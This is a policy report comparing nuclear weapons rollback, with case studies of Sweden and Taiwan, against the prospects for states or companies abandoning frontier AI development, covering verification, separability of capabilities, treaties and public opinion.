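# Could Frontier AI Development Be Abandoned the Way Nuclear Weapons Programs Were?

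## What nuclear rollback was, and what giving up frontier AI would mean

Nuclear rollback is a state's decision to end a nuclear weapons program or dismantle finished weapons. About thirty states have considered or started such a program since the late 1930s. Roughly two-thirds of them gave up, including Sweden, Taiwan and South Africa. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea.

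Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. Scholars, diplomats and the heads of AI companies often compare it with nuclear technology, mostly to propose a similar institution for AI. António Guterres, as United Nations Secretary-General, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, have both held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model. Rollback is a different comparison. If states could give up nuclear weapons, perhaps a state or company able to build frontier AI could give that up too. Governments might even bring this about by restricting sales of advanced AI chips, as the United States does with China, or such controls might only delay frontier AI development.

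### Counting the programs

Political scientists classify states by how far they went toward acquiring nuclear weapons. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) uses three stages. A state considers nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether they could and should acquire them, or if it builds up relevant capabilities without a dedicated program. It pursues them once it has an active program to acquire weapons or the ability to build them at short notice. It possesses them once it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver. A test explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for possession.

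*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts thirty-one countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program, seventeen that launched one, and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The number of launches is not quite firm, since another summary of the paper, from June 2017, gives sixteen. Our World in Data extended Bleek's series to 2023 and checked the recent years against information from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. According to the updated data in its *Nuclear Weapons*, South Africa is the only country that has dismantled a whole arsenal, and in recent years only Iran has pursued weapons and only Syria has considered them.

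Of the 31 states that explored building nuclear weapons, 20 stopped. Of the 17 that launched a program, seven ended it, nine still have weapons, and Iran had not stopped. On these figures, the familiar statement that most states gave up is true of states that explored the bomb but not of those that tried to build one.

Other scholars get different totals, largely because they use different definitions. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, date a program from the year a country's highest decision maker authorized it to the year that office terminated it. They list 21 states with programs, and eleven of those programs had ended by 2002. They note that the political scientist Ariel Levite's longer list includes Canada, Italy, Norway and Switzerland as states that tried and gave up, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as states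 that had weapons and surrendered them. Our World in Data doesn't count those last three as possessors, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their soil. Broad definitions like Levite's raise the apparent success rate. Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, counts about three countries that gave up for every one that kept its arsenal, compared with a little over two to one in Bleek's figures.

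Secrecy also makes nuclear programs hard to date. Where no leader's order is on record, Jo and Gartzke use the year in which a state's nuclear activity noticeably increased, which is a judgment call. Their entry for Yugoslavia gives a start date of 1948 in the heading and 1953 in the text. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that program dates are ambiguous throughout this literature and that scholars seldom check whether their findings hold up under a different coding.

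A list of ended programs also omits why they ended, which matters more than the dates for a comparison with AI. Jo and Gartzke's eleven include Germany and Japan, whose programs stopped in 1945 because both countries lost a war.

### Abandonment, delay, exclusion and pause

This report uses four terms to distinguish these endings. *Abandonment* means that an actor chooses to stop when it could continue, and does not resume although it could. Argentina and Brazil did this in 1990, when they signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy and ended their weapons work. *Delay* means that an actor keeps trying but reaches a capability later than it otherwise would. The researcher Matthijs Maas writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that bureaucratic infighting delayed the Soviet Union's first force of intercontinental missiles, which it did eventually get. *Exclusion* means that an actor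 still wants the capability but lacks the means to keep up. Egypt had nuclear ambitions in the late 1950s and 1960s but never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium. A *pause* is a stop that is expected to be temporary, such as when a company halts a training run for two weeks while its engineers repair a security fault.

These can be hard to tell apart at the time. India's prime minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorized a nuclear explosives project in late 1964. Indira Gandhi revoked the authorization in 1966, then authorized another project in 1972, and India exploded a device in 1974. According to Jo and Gartzke, a group of scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Center kept developing explosives from 1967 to 1971 without official permission. Someone reading only the cabinet's papers in 1968 would have recorded the program as abandoned, even though work was continuing in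 the laboratory.

Some states also deliberately stop at a point from which they can restart. Levite calls this "nuclear hedging" in *Never Say Never Again* and places it between pursuit and rollback. Some hedgers may really have given up, though. Mattiacci and Jones modeled how states move between pursuit, acquisition and reversal, and found that latent nuclear capability makes all three more likely. A state that could restart easily risks less by stopping. If the same holds for AI, demanding that a developer destroy its data centers and dismiss its researchers would give outsiders better proof of abandonment but make abandonment less likely.

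### What an actor would have to give up, and how anyone would know

Training a frontier model means adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until it performs well on a vast body of text, code and practice tasks. This takes many thousands of specialized chips, running together in data centers for weeks or months, and a great deal of electricity. It also takes researchers who know what to train on and how to keep the run from failing, and enough money to pay for all this before the model earns anything. The chips come through a narrow supply chain. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while the American company Nvidia dominates design. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from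 the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind.

An outsider who wanted to establish that one of these actors had abandoned frontier AI would first need to find a decision by someone with the authority to make it. That means a company's board or whoever controls the company, or a government whose order binds every developer on its territory. The actor must also have had the means to continue, because a company that runs out of money or chips has dropped out rather than chosen to stop, even if it announces otherwise. Its conduct must then match the decision. It would do no large training runs at home or on rented machines abroad, sell its computing clusters or use them for other work, disperse its training team, and make no attempt to get the same capability by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs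 of a stronger one. Finally, the stop must last, preferably through a period when a rival pulled ahead and resuming looked attractive.

Only some of this is observable. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews the scholarship on verification and finds widespread concern about software, which is opaque and changes quickly. Mauricio Baker, in one of the reviewed studies, is more hopeful and argues that verification could work if inspectors concentrated on hardware. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they do not emit radiation.

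Model weights are even harder to verify. Deleting a trained model is roughly like dismantling a warhead, but a model is a file, and no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone. Evidence about new training runs is therefore a better test. It is also more relevant, because a developer that keeps its old models but trains no successors will soon no longer be at the frontier.

### Four conditions that helped nuclear programs end

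Explanations of nuclear rollback often cite four circumstances: states could separate the weapon from the civilian technology, one government owned the program, a treaty with inspections existed, and something replaced the security that the weapon offered. None of these was present in every case. Frontier AI seems to lack most of them, so it matters how much each one contributed to rollback.

Separability meant that a government could give up the bomb and keep its power stations. Physics alone did not separate the two. Power reactors produce plutonium, and a civilian program trains engineers and gives a government an excuse to buy sensitive equipment. Yet Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely than other states to pursue weapons, or to succeed once they had a weapons program.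 Miller's explanation is political. Civilian programs buy from foreign firms and usually come with inspections, so foreign intelligence services have more to watch, and a country with such a program has more to lose from sanctions. Governments that feared the spread of weapons worked to keep civilian nuclear power separate from weapons programs.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI has no similar line between peaceful and dangerous technology. A reactor can run without bomb-grade enrichment or the reprocessing of spent fuel, they point out, whereas the same AI system that helps chemists design drugs could help someone make a neurotoxin. They overstate the difference when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since energy programs can use it to recycle fuel. The contrast still holds, because inspectors could at least watch for reprocessing, and nobody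 has identified a step in training that only a dangerous model requires.

Jo and Gartzke's coding rule is workable only because each nuclear program had a single owner, so there was usually one person who could order it ended. Brazil's armed services ran secret parallel projects outside IAEA control, but President Fernando Collor still ended them in 1990. India's disobedient scientists show that ownership did not guarantee control, but it gave leaders a program they could order closed. AI development is mostly private. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. A company's board can stop only its own company's work. A government that wanted to stop AI development would have to require every company to stop, against the interests of their investors and customers.

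The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the condition people think of first, and its record is the most mixed. Under it, most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspecting and accounting for nuclear material. An essay excerpted on the history site Bunk likens the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Israel already had a weapons program, and by Jo and Gartzke's dates the other five started or restarted one during the 1970s. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa later ended their programs while still outside the treaty. Mattiacci and Jones find that the wider non-proliferation regime discouraged states from starting programs, but also that states with programs became less likely to give them up. One plausible reason is that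 a government that starts a program despite general disapproval probably wants it badly. Whatever the reason, the treaty seems better at keeping states from starting than at getting them to quit, and the leading AI developers have already started.

South Korea illustrates the role of security. President Park Chung-hee ordered work on ways to produce nuclear weapons in 1971, and South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France the following year. In 1975, after the United States had guaranteed its protection, South Korea ratified the NPT. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, tested the general pattern on states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. Lasting commitments to cooperate did most to encourage reversal, while coercion sometimes worked and sometimes led the target to speed up its program. Petrovics suggests that every policy also sends a signal,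 and that a threatened state learns it has an enemy, which gives it a reason to want the bomb. The study counts even small steps away from a weapon as reversal, so its findings are not limited to states that abandoned their programs.

It is less clear what could serve this purpose for AI. A government that fears a rival's AI might stop in return for a guarantee, or for proof that the rival had stopped too, but neither would make up for a company's lost revenue.

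### How far the comparison holds

In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are restrained, and lists many that somebody could have pursued and did not. Japan's Tokugawa government banned firearms for 250 years. The United States dropped a plan to keep half a billion copper needles in orbit as a radio reflector, and Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb was never built. The list also includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace, and because people assume afterwards that it would never have worked. The essay also lists an AI case from the early 1990s, when DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing.

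A fair number of these projects ended because they cost too much or promised too little, so they offer little guidance about a technology that already has profitable uses. Maas acknowledged this in August 2022. According to Maas, restraint had been easier where a technology had a long, uncertain development path with no profitable uses along the way, where a single institution owned it, or where the public disliked it, and all of these conditions seemed weaker or absent for AI. ChatGPT appeared that fall and had 100 million users within months, so AI's profitable uses now set it even further apart from the abandoned technologies.

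Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and concludes that scholars do learn from the comparison, even though the technologies differ so much. The comparison is useful in three ways that don't require the technologies to be alike. Scholars can borrow concepts such as deterrence from nuclear strategy. They can also find warnings in nuclear diplomacy. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed to lock in American dominance, and a treaty that froze one country's lead in AI could meet the same response. Finally, the early proposals for nuclear control make bold ideas for AI respectable to discuss.

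This is persuasive up to a point, but the method favors the conclusion. Hatz included only works that set out to draw such lessons, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. The review sorts the literature under four headings (early development, international strategy, institutions and treaties, domestic safety rules), with no heading for states that gave up their weapons programs. AI scholars appear to have made the least use of the part of nuclear history closest to abandonment.

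AI Frontiers rejects the framework outright for three reasons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no input that a few suppliers can withhold indefinitely, as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, rivals learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them, so export controls work only for a time. Third, the value of AI rises gradually, while even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The commentary instead favors governments working through standards bodies modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization.

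The point about inputs is a strong argument against trying to shut others out for good, but a weaker one against abandonment, which depends on what an actor wants. Argentina and Brazil gave up in 1990 even though they still had their nuclear expertise and uranium had not become scarce. The other two grounds are stronger objections. A state that renounced frontier AI would forgo gains in medicine, industry and defense at once, whereas a state that renounced the bomb gave up one weapon. And because AI improves by degrees, no single threshold separates a developer that has given up from one that has merely slowed down. AI Frontiers allows that a superintelligence, if built, might be an exception, because it could give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. AI would then resemble the bomb more closely, and a treaty would have a clearer line to draw, but every party would also have a stronger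 reason to cross it.

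## Sweden: a weapons option built into a civilian power program

For almost twenty years, Swedish planners intended the same reactors to serve both nuclear weapons and civilian power. Sweden eventually gave up its weapons program but kept its nuclear power stations. This makes it a good case for studying how a state separates a dangerous technology from a useful one, and whether anyone could do the same with AI.

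### One program for electricity and plutonium

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Sweden's military leaders asked the new National Defense Research Agency (FOA in Swedish) how the country might use the technology. In 1947 the government founded AB Atomenergi to develop civilian nuclear power, keeping four-sevenths of the shares and leaving the rest to 24 Swedish companies. In 1949 the two organizations agreed that FOA would run weapons research, while Atomenergi would build the reactors and a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel (Thomas Jonter, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, 2019).

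The choice of reactor suited both partners. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, which Sweden had in large quantities, though of low quality. The alternative was enriched uranium, which the United States was barely willing to sell at the time and Sweden could not afford to make. A heavy-water reactor can also produce plutonium pure enough for weapons if its operators change the fuel often. By using its own uranium, Sweden would have a source of plutonium that no foreign supplier had a right to inspect.

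FOA concluded in 1955 that Sweden could build a weapon once it had plutonium, and it planned for an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, chiefly for use against an invading army. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) describes a 1962 military study of a program in which attack aircraft would carry bombs of 5 to 50 kilotons. The first bomb could be ready in 1972, and the program would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and the means of delivery. Spread over 1965 to 1975, the cost would be about 5 percent of the defense budget.

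No Swedish government decided to build nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Tage Erlander's Social Democratic Party was divided, and in 1956 he persuaded the party's board to postpone the decision. Two years later, parliament approved money only for "protection research", or research into defense against a nuclear attack. In practice, this became a way to keep the weapons option open. Jonter finds that FOA overstepped the limit a few times, for example in 1960, when it asked Atomenergi for the cost and location of a plutonium factory.

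When Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, it still had no reprocessing plant and no secure supply of heavy water, and its engineers had not finished adapting an aircraft to carry the bomb. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, estimates that Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. I count Sweden as a case of abandonment because a rich country with trained scientists could have filled those gaps. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, puts Sweden closer to the bomb, with everything in place by the late 1950s. This seems to overstate its progress, because plutonium can't be separated from spent fuel without reprocessing. Cole also calls the Swedish decision more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, although it has lasted for more than half a century.

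### How cheap American uranium split the program

In the mid-1950s, the United States began offering friendly countries nuclear material and know-how under its Atoms for Peace program, partly because it expected to control their programs better by helping than by refusing. A January 1956 agreement let Sweden buy enriched uranium and heavy water for research, on condition that it not use them for weapons.

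At the end of the 1950s, the United States cut its uranium prices sharply. *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden* (Jonter, 2002) describes the response of a Swedish government committee, which calculated in 1959 that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more than American imports. The committee's members from private industry wanted to import, even if that meant accepting foreign inspectors, but the majority voted to go ahead with a large Swedish uranium plant for the sake of self-sufficiency.

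That majority could not hold out for long, because cheap enriched uranium also made light-water reactors, which need it as fuel, a less expensive source of electricity than heavy-water reactors. Weapons-grade plutonium is also harder to get from the spent fuel of light-water reactors. In 1965 a private consortium ordered Sweden's first commercial light-water reactor. In 1966 the United States guaranteed uranium deliveries for thirty years, enough to load the first six Swedish power reactors, and Sweden promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes.

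The military planners had settled on Marviken, a heavy-water power station near Norrköping, as their source of plutonium. They soon learned that, mainly for financial reasons, Marviken would probably start up on enriched American uranium, which would give the United States inspection rights. Its operators could have switched to Swedish uranium later, but according to an internal memorandum, this would have caused delay, cost far more and been almost impossible to conceal. The reprocessing plant also faced obstacles. It had to be large to be profitable, several European countries were building a shared one in Belgium, and the power program did not expect to need a Swedish plant before 1975.

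By 1965 the military chiefs saw that the civilian program was going ahead without regard to their needs. To get a bomb, Sweden would now have to build a reactor solely to produce plutonium. The defense staff estimated that 100 weapons made this way would cost 1.95 billion kronor, no more than the most expensive option of 1962. It also asked FOA to plan research that would shorten the time between a decision to build weapons and the first weapon. FOA requested 6 million kronor, but in its 1966 budget the government refused to fund such research and granted half the sum for other defense studies. Jonter considers the weapons plans to have ended in practice at this point, two years before the treaty.

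Cheap fuel meant that Sweden could no longer prepare for a bomb within its civilian program, though it did not make a bomb impossible or unaffordable. As long as reactors and a reprocessing plant had a use in the power program, the government could let the preparations continue without asking anyone to vote for a bomb. Once a weapon needed its own facilities, ministers had to openly approve or reject them.

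Whether the United States planned this is uncertain. Jonter writes in the 2019 article that it lowered the price to restrain proliferation, but in the 2001 study this motive is only presumed. The Swedes were suspicious at the time, and in January 1963 the chemist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, about it. Seaborg replied that the low price had no political motive. The ban on military use was deliberate, and the choice of reactor could not have replaced it because, as Miller notes, light-water reactors can also produce plutonium usable in weapons. Sweden's were a poor route to the bomb because the fuel came with inspections and the country had nowhere to reprocess it.

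### Other reasons Sweden stopped

The armed forces had also become less eager for the bomb. The air force would have received most of the nuclear money, so the navy and the other services feared for their own budgets. Even air force officers worried that the bomb would crowd out a new fighter aircraft. Sweden also had permission to buy and manufacture American missiles, and this dependence gave the United States leverage after Washington adopted a firm policy against a Swedish bomb in 1960.

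In the same year the National Security Council, which advises the American president, declared that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. Swedish commanders seem to have sensed the change and assumed that American nuclear weapons now protected them, although the United States had not given Sweden an explicit promise like the one Taiwan had.

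All this helps to explain why the military stopped pressing for a decision to build, but it explains less well why the preparations ended. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research money. Yet the chiefs of staff were still discussing a stockpile of heavy water and uranium that year. They wanted to keep the weapons option open, but the government declined to pay for doing so.

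Cole puts more weight on strategy and the national budget. Soviet officials warned that a neutral country's bomb would not be treated as neutral, and Swedish leaders came to think a Swedish bomb would attract an attack rather than prevent one. Cole also argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons together. The officers who put the cost of the weapons at five percent of the defense budget, which does not sound prohibitive, wanted the weapons and had reason to keep the estimate low.

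Public opinion changed more than anything else. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes favored acquiring nuclear weapons and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965, 17 percent were in favor and 69 percent were against. The Social Democratic women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, campaigned against the bomb from inside the governing party. Churches, labor unions and temperance societies joined the campaign. Newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959.

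It is hard to say how much this shift contributed to the decision. Prime Minister Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, when supporters of the bomb still slightly outnumbered opponents, and was privately against it by 1961, so he was not simply following the polls. Opposition probably mattered most by making it dangerous for his divided party to approve the bomb, which made postponement the safest course. Each year of delay gave the campaigners more time, and the power companies more time to discover that American fuel was cheaper. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skill in managing the delay.

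### Can developers remove the dangerous part of a frontier model?

Sweden eventually separated its civilian nuclear power program from its weapons option, and kept only the first. Frontier AI would be easier to give up if developers could similarly keep what customers pay for and drop what makes the models dangerous.

One way would be for a government to allow any number of narrow models and forbid general ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is valuable to biologists and cannot break into a computer network. The government would still have to watch some narrow models closely, such as those for drug design, but it would know which ones.

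Developers could also train a general model without the dangerous material. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose weights it planned to publish. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, while preserving its general programming skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts. On a test of coding agents, according to the same article, the released model scored 65.7 percent, just behind Anthropic's Claude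 Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot gave up a little hacking ability and still had a competitive product. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent of the same tasks. Further training added 57 percentage points without the filter and 48 with it, so the filter canceled about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot's engineers may have missed some of the relevant material, but it seems likelier that most of the improvement in hacking came from the model getting better at programming in general, which no filter can remove without spoiling the product.

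Kimi K3 itself offers some evidence on the other side. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes a model that came close to the American leaders on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in hacking and mathematics. A model can evidently be strong in some abilities and weak in others, but this gap may only reflect how Moonshot trained K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the gap with American allegations that Moonshot had distilled one of Anthropic's models, which could have made K3 perform like a frontier model on common tasks without giving it the harder skills. About three months later, K3's successor had more than doubled the score on Moonshot's hacking test, even with the filter.

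Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing an open model more capable of cyberattacks than any already freely available. By its own account the release met that aim, because an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7 percent. However, anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, including on the material Moonshot removed.

The best argument that no such division is possible is that AI companies sell general models whose abilities are also useful to attackers. A developer pays for one training run and sells the result to programmers, lawyers and accountants, many of whom want help with tasks the developer never anticipated. A company limited to narrow models would have to choose each market in advance and train for it separately. Customers pay for a coding agent because it can read unfamiliar software, find faults in it, use tools and persist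 through many steps, and an attacker wants an agent that can do the same. Even the ability to find security holes has legitimate buyers, and Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations check their own software.

Regulators face the same overlap. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious software, and to restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Officials can apply such a rule to a specialized product, but they would find it much harder to apply to a general model that writes accounting software for one customer and could write malicious software for the next.

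How much developers can remove also depends on the danger. Filtering should work best when the danger lies in specialized knowledge that few customers need, such as how to make a virus spread more easily between people. It helps much less with the risk that a model could escape human control, because the relevant capability is planning and acting over long periods without supervision, which companies are competing to sell.

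Sweden's power companies had no commercial reason to defend the heavy-water reactors that the military preferred, because light-water reactors produced the same electricity for less money. No one offers AI customers a safer model that does everything a frontier model does at a lower price. A government could try to create such an option by subsidizing filtered models, or a supplier could attach conditions to its chips, as the United States did to its uranium. But the uranium contracts could prohibit a specific use that inspectors could look for. A comparable clause for AI would have to specify a capability that developers can leave out of a model, which so far they can do only in part.

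### Public opinion in Sweden and the United States

The separation of nuclear weapons from nuclear energy also helped Swedish campaigners, because Swedes could oppose the bomb without giving up nuclear energy. A 1970 government account, which Jonter quotes, describes political support for nuclear energy as total at a time when the bomb was bitterly controversial.

Americans in 2026 are uneasy about AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute. In that poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans), and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites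 a Quinnipiac poll from the same month in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These majorities are about as large as the Swedish one of 1965, but Swedes were answering whether their country should acquire a particular weapon, while Americans were giving their view of how fast a technology is developing. Someone who finds AI development too fast may want it slower without wanting it to stop. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation.

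On November 3, 2026, voters considered 41 local ballot measures on data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 40 results in favor of limits. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for new developments. Elsewhere, voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected several proposals to open land to data centers. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

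The campaigns were mostly about the buildings. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution. A resident with these concerns might have voted the same way about an aluminum smelter. A data center ban also blocks harmless AI along with dangerous AI, since the same building can train a frontier model or process a hospital's records. The Swedish equivalent would have been to let people who disliked the bomb vote only against power stations.

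So far this opposition has affected where companies can build and what candidates talk about. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, expects approval to become harder to get in the towns that voted for limits. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71 percent of residents polled in October favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers," won the state's Senate race. Democrats did well across the country that day, so the issue may not have decided the race.

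No leading American developer has given up training frontier models because of it. A company that loses a site in one town can look for another, and Ohio alone has more than 200 operating data centers. President Donald Trump resisted calls for a slowdown, including from heads of AI companies, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

Erlander's government could end the Swedish program by declining one budget request, and Sweden had no bomb while the government delayed. When the U.S. government delays, companies continue training AI models. Voters who want that to change would need a government willing to act against the companies, and they do not yet see a party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

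## Taiwan: an ally made to stop by its protector

Taiwan had a defense treaty with the United States and wanted to continue its nuclear weapons program, but stopped because the United States insisted. Sweden, by contrast, had no formal promise of American protection and stopped mostly for its own reasons. American officials obtained promises from Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, kept finding signs that the work was going on, and closed the program in 1988. The case tests the idea that a state will give up a dangerous technology if a stronger state looks after its security.

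### Why Taiwan wanted the bomb

The Republic of China's Nationalist government lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 but kept control of Taiwan. In 1958 the United States refused to supply Taiwan's forces with nuclear weapons, and Taiwan apparently began its own research the same year, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, badly shook President Chiang Kai-shek, who told American officials that a single attack could wipe out the island. He doubted that the threat of American retaliation would prevent such an attack.

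In 1967 the defense ministry proposed a $140 million weapons program, and the physicist Wu Ta-you, Chiang's science adviser, argued against it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits Wu with talking Chiang out of the plan. *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the same institute's summary of a later book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, concludes that he failed to slow the program. Both can be true, because Taiwan went ahead by another route. In 1969 it bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that India used for its 1974 explosion. The CIA estimated in 1972 that this reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). Taiwan still needed a reprocessing plant and approached companies in West Germany, Belgium, France and the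 Netherlands.

American protection weakened over the same years. The United States cut its annual military aid from $30 million to $7 million in 1970, promised Beijing in 1972 that it would eventually withdraw its forces from Taiwan, and removed its nuclear weapons from the island in 1974. Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son and Taiwan's premier, wrote to President Gerald Ford twice asking him to reaffirm the defense treaty. Ford's first reply mentioned a commitment to Taiwan's security, but his second, a year later, offered only a "prudent regard" for the vital interests of its people.

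Taiwan started its nuclear program because it feared China, and seems to have continued it because it also feared abandonment by the United States. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, Taiwan's leaders wanted to be able to build a device within a few months, presumably too fast for Beijing or Washington to stop them. They did not plan to test a bomb or build a stockpile. This was hedging in Levite's sense. It also made promises easy to give, since Taiwan could truthfully say it had no weapons and had not decided to build any.

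### Three promises in three years

In 1973 American officials warned Taiwan that buying a reprocessing plant would endanger their help with its nuclear power stations, and the foreign minister replied that his government had dropped the idea. In the summer of 1976 the Americans learned that Taiwan was negotiating with a Dutch firm. An IAEA inspector also saw signs of secret reprocessing work at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which ran the Canadian reactor. This time the Americans said that the whole relationship, including security ties, was at risk. Chiang Ching-kuo promised the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, that all reprocessing research would end, and his cabinet repeated the pledge in public.

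Within months the Americans found that INER was still in touch with the Dutch firm. The reactor's fuel pond was then found to have an exit port, not covered by IAEA safeguards, through which staff could have removed spent fuel. Nobody found evidence that they had, but the new Carter administration demanded a say over the entire program. It told Taiwan to put every present and future nuclear facility under its cooperation agreement with the United States, end all work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water, suspend the reactor and hand over its plutonium. It also told Taiwan to avoid anything the United States judged useful for making a nuclear explosive.

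Chiang accepted in April 1977. Taiwan canceled the Dutch deal, closed a laboratory that could have separated small amounts of plutonium, and suspended the reactor's operation. Only a few INER officials knew why the reactor had stopped, and the others heard that it was undergoing routine maintenance.

The reactor restarted in 1978. That summer an American team visited the Chungshan Institute, a military research center, and left suspecting a secret uranium enrichment program. The institute's director had not wanted to let the team in, and did not support his government's statements against weapons work. By then a new American law allowed the president to cut off nuclear exports to a country that violated its nuclear agreements. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang in September, and Unger found Chiang more annoyed than he had ever seen him. Chiang complained that few other countries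 would tolerate such treatment. Within a week he promised, more categorically than before, that Taiwan had no intention of developing nuclear weapons or any nuclear device.

Albright and Stricker find that the 1977 agreement forced Taiwan to temporarily halt secret weapons research, and an American team that visited in May 1979 saw nothing suspicious. But parts of the agreement were ambiguous, and it left the reactor and its scientists in place. In 1978 the American embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons, according to a National Security Archive document collection.

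### An informant inside the program

The United States recognized Beijing in January 1979, and its defense treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. At a defense symposium in Taiwan around that time, a senior official argued, against much opposition, that the country need not suffer by keeping its nuclear promise strictly. In 1982 the United States told China that it would reduce arms sales to Taiwan. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to reach the point where it could produce nuclear weapons within three to six months, which was as long as the military thought Taiwan could hold out against a Chinese attack. INER also began building a secret plant to separate plutonium.

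INER's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, was working for the CIA. He had trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and led the development of computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions. Cheung interviewed Chang for *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Chang agreed to talk to the agency in 1980 and became an informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer in a Taipei safe house to answer questions, and he photographed sensitive documents. Chang thought a bomb might cause the war it was supposed to prevent, because the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had threatened to use force if Taiwan acquired one.

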